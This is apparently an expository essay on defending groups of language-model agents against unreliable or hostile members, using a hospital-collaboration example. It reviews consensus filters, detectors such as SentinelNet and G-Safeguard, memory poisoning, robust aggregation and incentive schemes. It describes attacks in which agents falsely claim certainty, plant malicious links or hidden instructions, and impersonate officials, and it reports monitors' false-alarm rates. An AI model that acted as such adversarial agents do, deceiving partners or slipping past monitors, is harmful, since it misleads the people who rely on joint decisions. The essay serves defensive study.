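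Both probes also depend on the sender when the agents belong to different organisations. The receivers can't see inside a partner's model unless they hold its weights, so the partner's owner has to run the internal probe and report the result, and a hostile hospital could falsely report 1.0.

### Letting the receiver do the scoring

Lee and colleagues therefore ignore whatever confidence the sender claims. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores the answers it receives:

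1. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents with which it has a direct link.
3. It scores each answer it receives. A prompt tells its model to solve the problem independently, evaluate the proposed answer and return a single number.
4. It looks at the neighbours whose answers scored below its own and drops the $F$ lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
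5. It reads the remaining answers, sorted by score, and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that it is right. It then scores the revised answer.
6. The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for $T$ rounds.

If $N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours and $s_{i\to j}$ is the score that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s answer, the neighbours that remain after step 4 are

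$$R_i = N_i \setminus \text{bottom}_F\{\, j \in N_i : s_{i\to j} < s_{i\to i} \,\}.$$

Suppose one hospital's agent scores its own diagnosis 0.7 and the other four 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With $F = 1$ it drops only the diagnosis scored 0.3, and with $F = 2$ it also drops the one scored 0.6. If it had scored its own diagnosis 0.2, it would have dropped none. An agent that scores its own diagnosis lowest therefore keeps all the others, including any from a malicious participant.

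With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, the method takes $n(1+2T)$ calls to a language model. Each agent makes one call for its first answer and two in each round, one for scoring and one for revising. Seven agents over six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven if each answered once. This assumes that an agent scores all the answers in one call. The published prompt scores one answer at a time, which would take nearly four times as many calls in a fully linked group of seven.

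Dropping neighbours can also split a network. Suppose two groups of hospitals have links within each group but only one link between the groups. If the agents at the two ends of that link drop each other, the groups may settle on different diagnoses. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be $(F+1)$-robust. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside its own group. In the hospital example, no member has more than one neighbour outside its group, so the network isn't even 2-robust. A network whose $n$ members are all directly linked is $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, so five fully linked hospitals could set $F$ to 2 at most.

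The guarantee applies if each reliable agent has at most $F$ unreliable neighbours, counting both faulty and adversarial ones. It ensures that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high, by that agent's own scoring, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. It also ensures that, after agents drop answers, at least one agent's information can still reach everyone else. It does not ensure that the group will find the right answer. If a reliable agent gives a correct but unfamiliar diagnosis a score of 0.2, a false diagnosis with a score of 0.3 can pass the filter.

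### How the two methods compare under attack

Lee and colleagues tested both methods against an agent that lies about its confidence. Most groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary. Each time, the adversary sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows results in per cent for fully linked groups after six rounds. "Group" is the accuracy of a majority vote by all seven agents, and the arrows show how the strong agents' accuracy changed.

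| Test and strong model | CP-WBFT, strong agents | CP-WBFT, group | Self-Anchored Consensus, strong agents | Self-Anchored Consensus, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems (GPT-4o mini) | 81 → 50 | 43 | 81 → 78 | 80 |
| Common sense, 30 questions (GPT-5) | 85 → 17 | 17 | 83 → 82 | 83 |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B) | 68 → 47 | 47 | 68 → 72 | 74 |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 78 → 0 | 0 | 74 → 67 | 77 |
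| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100 → 10 | 10 | 100 → 93 | 93 |

The last test, on competition mathematics, had three adversaries and no weak agents. In all five tests, relying on the sender's confidence failed badly. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every problem before the exchange, but its agents abandoned most of their correct answers when adversaries merely claimed to be certain. A hospital shouldn't weight a partner's diagnosis by how confident the partner says it is.

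The case for Self-Anchored Consensus is weaker. In four of the five tests, the strong agents would have scored slightly higher if they had ignored all the other agents. On HMMT-25, a majority vote before any discussion would have scored 100%, since four of the seven agents had every answer right. The method did help the weak agents, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%, which is useful to a group that doesn't know which of its agents are weak. But a plain vote without discussion would be a harder baseline to beat than CP-WBFT, and it would take far less computation.

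The adversary used against CP-WBFT sent answers to an unrelated question, which are easy to score low. A saboteur with any skill would send a plausible wrong solution instead. In a smaller test with 30 problems, Lee and colleagues replaced the weak agents with more adversaries, and the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 93%. With so few problems, the rise may be chance, but it would also be expected if irrelevant answers are easier to filter out than honest mistakes.

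Even when the receiver does the scoring, the sender can influence the score, because the receiver's model reads the sender's text while scoring it. A persuasive false argument or instructions hidden in the answer could raise the score. The scores also depend on the receiver's reliability. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident faulty agent may give correct answers low scores, drop them and keep its error. If several hospitals' models share a mistake, they will probably score one another's wrong answers highly.

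The group has to choose $F$ as well. In the main tests, $F$ was 3, which matched the number of unreliable agents, but real hospitals wouldn't know that number. Some bad answers stay in if $F$ is too low, while confident agents discard honest advice if it is too high. In a fully linked group of five with $F = 2$, an agent that scores its own answer above all the others ignores two of its four neighbours in every round, even if all of them are honest and competent.

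Three unreliable agents out of seven exceeds the one-third bound, but the two results concern different problems. Lamport and colleagues' generals can check a report only by asking one another. Lee and colleagues' agents answer questions with a definite right answer and can work through each problem themselves. A diagnosis can be either kind of problem. If all five hospitals have the same scan, each agent can read it and compare its reading with the others'. If one hospital reports a result from its own laboratory, the other agents can judge whether it is plausible but can't work out what the laboratory found.

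## When should a participant be shut out, and how?

The filters in the last section discard answers one round at a time, so every member still takes part in the next question. If one hospital's agent keeps failing, the other four may want a more lasting remedy. The choice of remedy depends mostly on how sure they are that the agent is at fault and how easily they could reverse the decision.

### Degrees of exclusion

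The mildest remedy is to give an agent less weight, which credibility scores already do gradually. The group can also block an agent's messages, so that it still reads what the others write but cannot influence them. In quarantine, the agent works alone on copies of real cases, and its answers go only into a log that the group can later compare with the pathology reports. Removal ends all contact and withdraws the agent's access to records and tools.

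Blocking or quarantining a faulty agent may be enough, since its neighbours' messages may still correct it and its owner can study the log and retrain it. But an adversary whose messages are blocked can still read patients' details, and it could learn from the log which of its tricks the group had noticed. If the group has good evidence of sabotage, it should immediately cut the links in both directions and explain its decision afterwards.

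Usually it won't have such evidence, but it can still compare the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is bad, $H$ the harm a bad agent would do by staying, and $B$ the benefit of keeping a good one. Exclusion is worthwhile if $pH > (1-p)B$, which means

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

For a single urgent case, the other four agents can manage without the fifth. If $B$ is a ninth of $H$, a suspicion of 10% is enough to block it. When the group is deciding whether to expel an agent already in quarantine, $H$ is small because the agent can do little further harm, while $B$ includes every future diagnosis that only this agent would have got right. The group therefore needs to be much surer before it expels a member than before it quarantines one.

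It is also hard to discover that an agent was expelled by mistake, because it produces no more answers that could turn out to be right. Quarantine makes such mistakes easier to find, since the agent keeps answering and its record can show that it is reliable.

### Half the suspects may be innocent

Suppose one agent in 20 is bad, and a detector flags 95% of bad agents and 5% of good ones. Among 400 agents, 20 are bad, and the detector flags 19 of them. It also flags 19 of the 380 good agents, so half of the agents it flags are good.

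A flag multiplies the odds that an agent is bad by 19 (0.95/0.05). The odds start at 1 to 19, so after one flag they are even, and half of the agents with one flag are bad. A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by 19 again, so about 95% of the agents with two flags are bad.

But the second flag may not be independent. Suppose one of the suspects comes from a children's hospital, and a detector trained on adults flags its correct diagnoses as wrong. The same detector will probably flag it again for the same reason, and so will another detector trained on similar data. If a good agent with one flag has a 50% chance of a second, instead of 5%, two flags leave odds of guilt of only 1.9 to one (0.95/0.5), and about a third of the agents with two flags are innocent. A different kind of evidence is more useful, such as pathology reports or a review of the cases by a doctor who doesn't know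 which agent is under suspicion.

False alarms also add up across members. With five good agents and a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector will flag at least one of them in 23% of rounds. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), which studies attacks on debates between agents, reports a similar figure for an actual monitor, which flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates with no attack. If the hospitals expelled every flagged member, and the false alarms were independent, they would lose all five good agents after about 45 rounds on average.

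### How much evidence is enough?

A long test does not solve this if the group keeps repeating it. A good agent fails the earlier test of 40 seeded questions about 4% of the time. If five good agents take a fresh version every month, the chance that at least one fails within a year is about 90%.

A sequential test instead keeps one running total for each agent and updates it after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in the 1940s. Suppose, as before, that a good agent is right 90% of the time and a poor one 70%. A wrong answer is three times as likely from the poor agent (0.3/0.1), and a right answer is 7/9 times as likely (0.7/0.9). The total starts at 1, and the group multiplies it by 3 after each wrong answer and by 7/9 after each right one. After $N$ cases with $m$ mistakes, it is

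$$\Lambda = 3^m \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{N-m}.$$

Multiplying the starting odds by $\Lambda$ gives the current odds that the agent is poor. If one agent in 20 is poor, $\Lambda$ must reach 361 (19 × 19) for the group to be 95% sure, which is the same evidence as two independent flags. Six mistakes in a row are enough, bringing $\Lambda$ to 729, but five bring it only to 243. A poor agent also gets some cases right, so reaching 361 takes about 40 cases on average.

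A good agent's total has at most a 1 in 361 chance of ever reaching 361, however long the group watches. The average multiplier for a good agent is exactly 1 (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9), so its total does not grow on average. If the chance of reaching 361 were higher than 1 in 361, the average total would exceed 1.

Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which the group clears the agent and stops testing. The limits are 19 and 1/19 if the risk of each kind of mistake is 5% and the starting odds are ignored. Three mistakes in a row cross the upper limit, and 12 right answers in a row cross the lower one. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 23 cases for a good agent and 17 for a poor one (the true averages are slightly higher), compared with 39 for a fixed-length test.

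The running total responds slowly to change. After 100 cases at 90% accuracy, an agent's total is typically around 0.00001. If a bad update then lowers the agent's accuracy to 70%, the total takes about 115 more cases to reach the limit of 361. The group can shorten this to about 40 cases by resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The group then loses the lifetime guarantee, because a good agent's total will eventually cross the limit, although on average this takes at least 361 cases.

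No version of the test corrects for a biased judge. If the judge wrongly marks 30% of the children's hospital's diagnoses as mistakes, the total will rise as it would for a poor agent.

### SentinelNet: removing the lowest scorers

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each language-model agent its own detector, which scores the other agents' messages during a debate. This design needs no central monitor, so it suits agents with separate owners.

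Recordings of real attacks are scarce, so Feng and Pan simulated attacks. They ran debates between five agents, one or two of them hostile, on questions with known answers. Depending on the debate, the attackers used persuasive rhetoric, exploited the layout of the network or inserted misleading information into messages between agents. The debates produced over 100,000 training pairs. Each pair has a good and a bad reply to the same context (the question and a summary of the debate so far), plus a reference answer.

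From these examples, a small Qwen model with three billion parameters learned to give each reply a score, $R$. Training minimised

$$-\log\sigma(R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{bad}}) - \alpha\log\sigma(R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{reference}}),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of the second term. The first term shrinks as the good reply outscores the bad one. Feng and Pan intend the second to keep the scores close to the facts, but as printed it rewards the model for scoring the good reply *above* the reference answer, which is an odd way to do so. The training labels depend on whether an answer was correct, so the detector may be learning to recognise error more than hostility.

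In each round, every protected agent ranks the replies, adds the agents that wrote the $k$ lowest-ranked ones to its own blacklist, and ignores those agents for the rest of the debate. A blacklisted agent can still talk to agents that have not blacklisted it. The detector makes each round take about 5% longer.

The tests used eight agents, three of them hostile, and covered six kinds of attack (three absent from the training data) and six sets of questions. By the third round, the group's accuracy was 90–94% under the weaker attacks and 83–88% under the stronger ones, compared with 97–98% without an attack. The headline claim that the method recovers 95% of the original accuracy therefore fits only the weaker attacks.

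Feng and Pan also claim to detect close to 100% of malicious agents within two rounds. In their detailed comparison, however, the method classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, flagged 8–13% of the honest ones and missed 9–14% of the malicious ones. These may be rates for a single round. If each round independently missed 12% of malicious agents, two rounds would miss only 1.4%. But agents are never removed from the blacklists during a debate, so a 10% false-alarm rate would grow to 19% over the same two rounds.

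The test groups also contained far more attackers than a real collaboration is likely to. A detector might catch 90% of hostile agents and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If three agents in eight are hostile, about 84% of the agents it flags will be hostile, but if only one in 20 is hostile, that share falls to about 32%.

A more basic problem is that the rule blacklists agents even when none of them is bad, because some agent always ranks last. Suppose a hospital's agent scores its four partners with $k = 1$, and all four are honest and equally good, so luck decides who comes last. The published procedure ranks everyone again in each round, including agents already on the blacklist. After three rounds, the hospital will have blacklisted 2.3 of its four partners on average, and after ten rounds 3.8. If one honest specialist always comes last, the hospital will always blacklist that specialist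 and no one else. Feng and Pan report no test of the detector in a group without attackers, so they don't measure this effect.

A minimum score is hard to set because the training loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same question. Adding 5 to every score for one question would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 2 could be good on one question and poor on another. A group could instead measure how far honest agents' scores normally fall below their peers' median, and flag an agent only if its gap is much larger. The group could then treat each flag as one piece of evidence in a sequential test, and block the agent temporarily while the test runs.

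### G-Safeguard: cutting links

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can flag any number of agents, including none. After each round, it draws a graph whose points are agents and whose links carry the messages that passed between them. It converts the text into lists of numbers, and a graph neural network combines each agent's own statements with those of its neighbours to estimate the probability that the agent is under an attacker's influence. In the next round, the system cuts every link from a flagged agent but leaves the links towards it in place. This suits a faulty agent that might still learn something, but it lets an adversary go on listening.

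Wang and colleagues trained the detector on groups of eight agents and then used it on groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. It reduced the share of agents behaving wrongly or maliciously after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5% in a group of 65, and from 25.9% to zero in a group of 20. The method also stopped most of an attack's spread in a smaller group running DeepSeek-V3, with one agent at the centre. Before any discussion, 24.7% of that group's answers to common-sense questions were wrong. After three rounds under attack, this rose to 74.4% with the links intact and 29.1% with them cut.

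The defence did worse against attacks through agents' tools. In the same layout, agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved 16.7% of the time without it and 25.0% of the time with it.

Feng and Pan found that G-Safeguard classified only 68–73% of agents correctly in their tests, while Wang and colleagues report over 80% in groups whose agents play different roles. Feng and Pan designed a rival method and used three attacks on which they had trained their own detector, so their result is weak evidence of which method would work better for the hospitals. Unlike theirs, G-Safeguard needs one observer who can read every message, and separate organisations may not agree to that.

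Detection also comes after the messages have arrived. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already compromised some of the other agents by the time the system identifies it.

### What stays behind in memory

A 2026 simulation by the company Emergence AI shows how long such traces can last. The company created eight towns with ten agents each, all able to use tools, exchange messages and keep long-term notes. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that, from the fourth day, the researchers planted links to a malicious page in the agents' mailboxes and on a town notice board. According to Inc. Russia, agents in all seven towns that survived long enough to face the attack recognised it and warned the others.

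None of the towns cleaned up after the attack. In one, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In another, an agent found the link in an old message 46 hours after the attack had ended and tried to open it again, but the page was offline by then. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

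A single return to a dead link doesn't show how common such relapses are, and Emergence AI sells business systems with the kind of protection the study recommends. The attacker was also an outsider, not an expelled member, but the mechanism doesn't depend on who wrote the message. *Emergence World* (2026), an earlier description of the platform, explains that it logs every observable event. The researchers therefore had a complete record, whereas five hospitals with separate logs might never notice a relapse.

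Waiting for old text to fade from an agent's memory is unreliable. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) describes a case in which the effect of false claims in an agent's memory peaked well after the last malicious message and never fell to zero. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested common ways of managing memory, such as cutting off old text, summarising it, and retrieving only the most relevant entries. None reliably removed malicious instructions.

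*Zombie Agents* recommends recording the source of every memory entry. When the hospitals expel an agent, they could then delete everything that came from it. They would also have to trace what others wrote after reading it. If the second hospital's agent summarised the expelled agent's claims in its own words, a search for the original author would miss the summary unless the record also listed the summary's sources. Deletion is easier where agents keep their notes in ordinary files that people can open, as the coding agents in *Bad Memory* (2026) do. Otherwise, the group can restore every memory to a copy from before the trouble began, but this would also erase all the honest work done since then.

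### What stays behind in shared weights

How completely a group can undo an expelled participant's contribution depends on how it combined the models. If the group averages the models' word probabilities, the expelled model stops influencing new answers as soon as the group disconnects it. If the group merged the models' weights and kept the originals, it can merge them again without the expelled one. Joint training is much harder to undo, even if the coordinator has kept every update.

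Suppose the shared model is a single number that starts at 0. Four honest hospitals have data that give a target of 0, while a fifth hospital's target is 10. In each round, every hospital proposes moving the model halfway to its own target, and the server averages the five proposals. The model moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The fifth hospital's share of these moves is 1 + 0.9 + 0.85 = 2.75. Subtracting that share from 1.75 gives −1, but the model would have stayed at 0 if only the four honest hospitals had taken part. The subtraction overshoots because the honest hospitals had already corrected some of the damage. After 20 rounds, the same subtraction would give about −14.

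The reliable method is to return to a copy of the model from before the fifth hospital joined and train again without it. This takes a lot of computation and is possible only if the other four still have their data. Research on "machine unlearning" aims to approximate the result with less computation. For example, the coordinator can replay the stored updates, leaving out those from the expelled hospital, and ask the others to train briefly to correct the result. Storing the updates is also a privacy risk.

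The group could also continue training without the expelled member. In the example, this halves the remaining error in every round, because the honest hospitals' data contradict it. But if the fifth hospital trained the model to miss one rare tumour, and none of the others has a case of it, further training may not correct the fault.

### Readmission

A group should be able to reverse an exclusion, especially since many suspects will be innocent. If the pathology reports show that a quarantined specialist was right, the group should restore its weight and find out why the detector failed. If the agent was faulty, its owner can submit a repaired version. The group can treat the repaired version as a newcomer, keeping it in quarantine and running the sequential test on fresh seeded cases. A saboteur could still behave well until it passes the test, or return under a new name.

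Changing an agent's instructions may not be enough to repair it. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories but kept each agent's persona prompt, the text that defines its character. Over the next 24 hours, each agent behaved according to the memory it had received. The contrast was unusually easy to see because one of the memories came from an agent that had fallen silent. Still, a hospital that rewrites its agent's prompt but keeps its old memory may be sending back much the same agent. The group should ask which memory the agent will use and test it with that memory loaded.

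## What if honest members want different things?

Most methods described so far treat a contribution that differs from the others as a sign of trouble. But honest members' contributions also differ, because they see different patients or because their owners want different things from the joint system. A rule strict enough to catch a saboteur will also penalise some honest members.

Suppose the five hospitals are training a shared model and have to choose the value of one weight. Each submits the value that works best for its own patients: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. The 3.0 comes from a children's hospital and is right for children. The mean of the five is 1.4. The median is 1.0, and would still be 1.0 if the children's hospital had sent 100 or had never joined. A trimmed mean gives 1.03, and Krum gives 1.0. With the median, trimmed mean or Krum, the children's hospital gets a model suited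 to adults even though it supplied data for the training.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much differences between honest members' data can reduce accuracy, even without attackers. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the 20 honest members held different ones. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Scores below 90% meant the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. When the members had similar data, all three rules scored between 97% and 99%.

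A saboteur can exploit honest differences without sending anything unusual. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, the bad members all copy one honest member, which makes that member's kind of data seem more common than it is. A filter cannot reject the copies for their content without also rejecting the original. With five mimics among 25 members who held different data, averaging, which offers no protection, scored 92.7%, while the median scored 64.3% and Krum 37.3%.

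### A limit on every method

Other methods have this problem too, not just medians. If the children's hospital is honest and every hospital counts equally, the right value is 1.4. If the fifth member is a saboteur that made up the 3.0, the right value is 1.0, the average of the other four. The server cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives the same five numbers in both. If it outputs 1.2, it is wrong by 0.2 either way, and any other value would be further off in one case.

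Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of members that are Byzantine. Let $f_j(x)$ be the loss of a model with weights $x$ on honest member $j$'s own data. The goal is to minimise $f$, the average loss of the set $G$ of honest members. The gradient $\nabla f_j(x)$ gives the direction in which member $j$'s loss rises fastest, and how fast it rises. Honest members with different data have different gradients, and $\zeta^2$ is an upper limit on how much they differ:

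$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} \lVert \nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

At the best possible model, the gradient of $f$ is zero. The theorem says that for any training method there are cases in which the method's answer $\hat{x}$ falls short of this by at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat{x}) \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4}.$$

The theorem assumes that the method does not know which members are honest. It holds even if every loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped curve with a single lowest point, the easiest kind to train on. More rounds of training do not help, because they cannot reveal who is honest. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular group may do better.

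The proof compares two cases, as the hospital example did. In the first, everyone is honest, but a fraction $\delta$ of the members have unusual data, and their gradients differ from the rest by $\zeta/\sqrt{\delta}$. In the second, those members are saboteurs who send the same gradients. The correct average includes their gradients only in the first case, so the correct averages in the two cases differ by $\delta \times \zeta/\sqrt{\delta}$, or $\zeta\sqrt{\delta}$. The method receives the same gradients in both cases and gives the same answer, so in at least one case that answer is wrong by at least half this difference. The squared error in that case is at least $\delta\zeta^2/4$.

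If each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value, then $\zeta^2$ is the variance of the five values, 0.644, and $\delta$ is one-fifth. The bound is 0.032, and the compromise of 1.2 has a squared error close to that, at 0.04.

The bound doubles if the possible share of bad members doubles, and quadruples if the differences between honest members double in size. A group of very similar hospitals therefore loses little by filtering strictly. A more varied group loses more, and much of the benefit of pooling seems to come from that variety.

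### Ways round the limit

The bound assumes that honest members' updates still differ at the best joint model, which may not be true. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if these differences shrink to nothing as the model approaches its best, the error can too, provided there are few enough attackers. Honest updates then grow more alike during training, so an attacker's updates stand out. This can happen with a large model, which can often fit every member's data at once. For example, a diagnostic model that takes a patient's age into account can learn one pattern for children and another for adults.

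That will not help if two hospitals want different answers for the *same* patient, because no model can satisfy both, however large it is. For example, one hospital would rather refer too many people to a heart specialist than miss a heart attack, while another has a full clinic and wants fewer referrals.

Karimireddy and colleagues also propose a simpler fix called bucketing. The server puts the members into random groups, usually pairs, averages each group's updates, and applies the median or Krum to the averages. This raised the median's accuracy in the test with rare digits from 80.4% to 95.6%. However, a bad member corrupts its whole pair's average, so the share of bad inputs can double. Bucketing would not help the children's hospital in a group of five either. The server would have two pairs and one hospital left over, and only one of the three averages could include the 3.0, so the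 median would always be between 1.0 and 1.1.

Another option, clipping, limits how far each member's value can be from a starting guess. If the guess is 1.0 and the limit is 1, the children's hospital's 3.0 counts as 2.0, and the average is 1.2. A saboteur's 100 would also count as 2.0. Clipping did as well as averaging in the test without attackers and scored 91.5% against the mimics. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it, but the guarantee they cite covers groups with at most a tenth bad members. Someone also has to choose the limit.

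### Members who exaggerate

The children's hospital has so far reported its real preference. Under a mean, it could do better by reporting 11, which would make the average exactly 3.0. The other four could bring the average back to 1.0 by reporting −1.5 each, the children's hospital could respond with a still larger number, and this could continue indefinitely. Under a median, the result is 1.0 whatever the children's hospital reports, so it gains nothing by lying, but it also can't get what its patients need.

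An exaggerating hospital is "rational" in the model of Aiyer and colleagues, meaning that it departs from the protocol when it gains by doing so. The model also includes Byzantine members and altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even when they would gain by departing from it. Classical theory counts every departure as a fault, and its guarantees hold only if few members are faulty. If all five hospitals exaggerate slightly in their own favour, all five are faulty and the guarantees no longer hold. Aiyer and colleagues therefore limit only the number of Byzantine members, to at most $(n-2)/3$ in a group of $n$, or one in a group of five. They assume that all the others are rational, and they design the protocol so that following it is in those members' interest.

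Whether a member counts as rational or Byzantine depends on what the designer knows. A rational member maximises a *known* utility function, or balance of costs and benefits. Members with unknown goals count as Byzantine, as do members that collude. For example, if a heart clinic's income from referrals is on record, the group can treat the clinic's agent as rational and plan for its bias. If that income is secret, the agent counts as Byzantine even though it behaves in the same way.

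Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service in which members store one another's files and a trusted authority decides who may join. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply with the wrong contents, the two messages together prove that it cheated. A missing reply is harder to punish, because the accuser may be lying. Members can therefore refuse to serve a peer that fails to send expected messages, or give extra work to one that answers late. Where a member can choose between two messages and nobody could prove which is proper, the protocol makes both take the same effort, so the wrong one offers no advantage.

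The hospitals could borrow that last idea. Nobody can prove that an opinion on a borderline case is biased, but the group could share out referred patients among several heart clinics in rotation. The clinic that owns the agent would then gain much less from an unnecessary referral.

### When rivals train together

A hospital may also benefit if its rivals' models are bad. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that train together but compete for customers. In the simplest version, the members pool their data to estimate an average. If $e_i$ is the squared error of member $i$'s final estimate and there are $N$ members, its reward is

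$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e_j - \lambda_i e_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how much it values its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors.

Such a member can distort the result for everyone else and still recover the honest result for itself. Suppose the children's hospital reports 11 instead of 3.0, and the server returns an average of 3.0. The hospital knows that adding 8 to its report raised the average by 1.6, so it can subtract 1.6 to get the honest average of 1.4. The other hospitals have only the distorted average. Every member can gain by distorting its report further, and Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which all the distortions are finite.

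Collaboration can still work if something limits the distortion. By their formula, if five similar members may each add at most as much random noise as their own estimates already contain, all of them will add the maximum. Each member's expected squared error is then a third of what it would be alone, compared with a fifth if everyone were honest.

To restore honesty, Dorner and colleagues propose payments. Each member pays in proportion to the squared distance between its report $m_i$ and the average report $\bar{m}$, and the other members share the money equally. Its net payment is

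$$p_i = C\lVert m_i - \bar{m} \rVert^2 - \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \lVert m_j - \bar{m} \rVert^2,$$

where $C$ sets the price. In a group of five, a lie of size $a$ raises the rivals' squared error by $a^2/25$ on average and costs the liar $15Ca^2/25$. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if $C$ is above 1/15. This assumes that members value money and accuracy on the same scale.

With $C$ at 0.1, the children's hospital pays 6.0 if it reports 11 and 0.24 if it honestly reports 3.0. This discourages lying, but even when the hospital is honest, it pays the four adult hospitals because it treats children. The theorem that honest members pay nothing on average assumes that all members draw their data from the same distribution and that nobody can predict being the outlier. A children's hospital can easily predict this. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that such members may stay away even though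 the model needs their data. They recommend keeping $C$ as low as possible and applying the scheme only to firms. They have not shown that the scheme withstands collusion, and a large enough coalition could pull the average towards itself to reduce its own payments.

In an experiment on the handwriting of 3,597 people, honest members paid little. About 90% of the writers paid less than 0.006 over the whole training run, while strong noise from a third of them raised the model's loss by 0.042. Replacing the mean with a median did not remove the incentive to cheat, because dishonest writers could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

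Dorner and colleagues also designed a version without money, in which the server sends a less accurate result to members whose reports stray from the average. They later found an error in its proof while trying to check the mathematics with a language model. The penalty only deters members that want to use the server's result. A member that ignores the result loses nothing when the server makes it less accurate, so it can distort its own reports without limit.

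### Can a trust score recognise self-interest?

Language-model agents can also negotiate over what their owners want. *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental marketplace in which agents bargain over a mobile network's capacity. In the main test, the customers were a video service in an airport lounge, a factory with robots and a network of city sensors. An optimiser calculates three possible deals. Improving any of them on one measure would make it worse on another. Each customer's agent argues for a deal, and a mediator recommends a compromise. The system passes on an agent's choice only if the agent's trust score is high enough.

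The score is

$$T = 0.15\,S + 0.85\,C,$$

where $S$ is "satisfaction" and $C$ is "coherence". Satisfaction has three equal parts: whether the agent chose a valid deal, how close that deal is to the efficient ones, and whether the mediator recommended it. Coherence depends mainly on whether the figures in the agent's argument are accurate (80%), and otherwise on its logic and wording. Agreement with the mediator is therefore worth 5% of the total, and an agent that openly holds out for its owner loses a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

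The penalty is modest, and an agent cannot earn much trust by agreement alone. A Llama model with one billion parameters got a perfect 5.00 for satisfaction but only 2.05 overall, because its coherence was so poor. GPT-4.1 got 3.88 for satisfaction and 4.83 overall.

But the score cannot distinguish self-interest from bad faith, because it takes the owner's stated needs as given. In the test, the factory's owner wrote that its robots needed control within five milliseconds, but the formal request allowed a network delay of at most two milliseconds. There may be a good technical reason for the gap, but the score would not show whether the owner was asking for more than it needed. A saboteur that quoted accurate figures and always accepted the mediator's choice could score close to 5.

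Agoran also has a judge model that looks for toxic messages. It can issue a warning, or a fine that temporarily reduces an agent's influence. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues tested the judge and its warnings on groups of five agents with different personalities. When the non-toxic agents were neutral in manner, the judge wrongly flagged 1 of their 180 messages. When they were disagreeable, it wrongly flagged 12 of 180 and missed 40 of the 270 toxic messages, up from 21. An honest hospital that refuses to give way is therefore more likely to be punished than one that goes along with the others. The judge might also miss a saboteur that stays polite.

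Warnings brought the toxic agents' proposals about 20% closer to the emerging consensus by the final rounds. This measure counts any move toward the consensus as an improvement, so it would also count an honest children's hospital giving up its objection after a warning.

In the main test, all the agents settled on the same deal within one round in each of four phases. But they had little to disagree about, at least in the phase for which the paper lists the deals, where all three gave the video service between 60.0 and 60.7 megabits per second and the factory a delay of 1.48 or 1.49 milliseconds. The test therefore provides little evidence about negotiations in which one member's gain is another's loss.

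### Where interest becomes misconduct

The drug company's agent described by Ko and colleagues has a conflict of interest, because the company wants to sell its own drugs even where a generic is equally effective and cheaper. The agent does nothing wrong if it says who owns it, recommends the company's drug and cites real trials. The hospital then knows whose agent is advising it and can discount the advice.

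One way to tell legitimate persuasion from misconduct is to ask whether the agent's tactic would still work if the hospital knew everything the agent knows. An open recommendation passes this test. Inventing a clinical guideline or impersonating a senior medical director fails it, and both would be misconduct even if the drug were excellent. They are also the easier tactics to stop, because the hospital can look up the guideline and reject any message sent in the director's name without the director's digital signature.

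Ko and colleagues do not discuss a harder case, in which an agent never mentions the generic. Everything it says may be true, and its messages may be properly signed, but the hospital would find the recommendation much less persuasive if it knew about the alternative. Sales staff routinely do this, so the company might not regard it as cheating. The group could agree in advance that any agent recommending a drug must also list cheaper equivalents. Leaving them out would then break a written rule, and another agent could check for it.

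### Making room for interests

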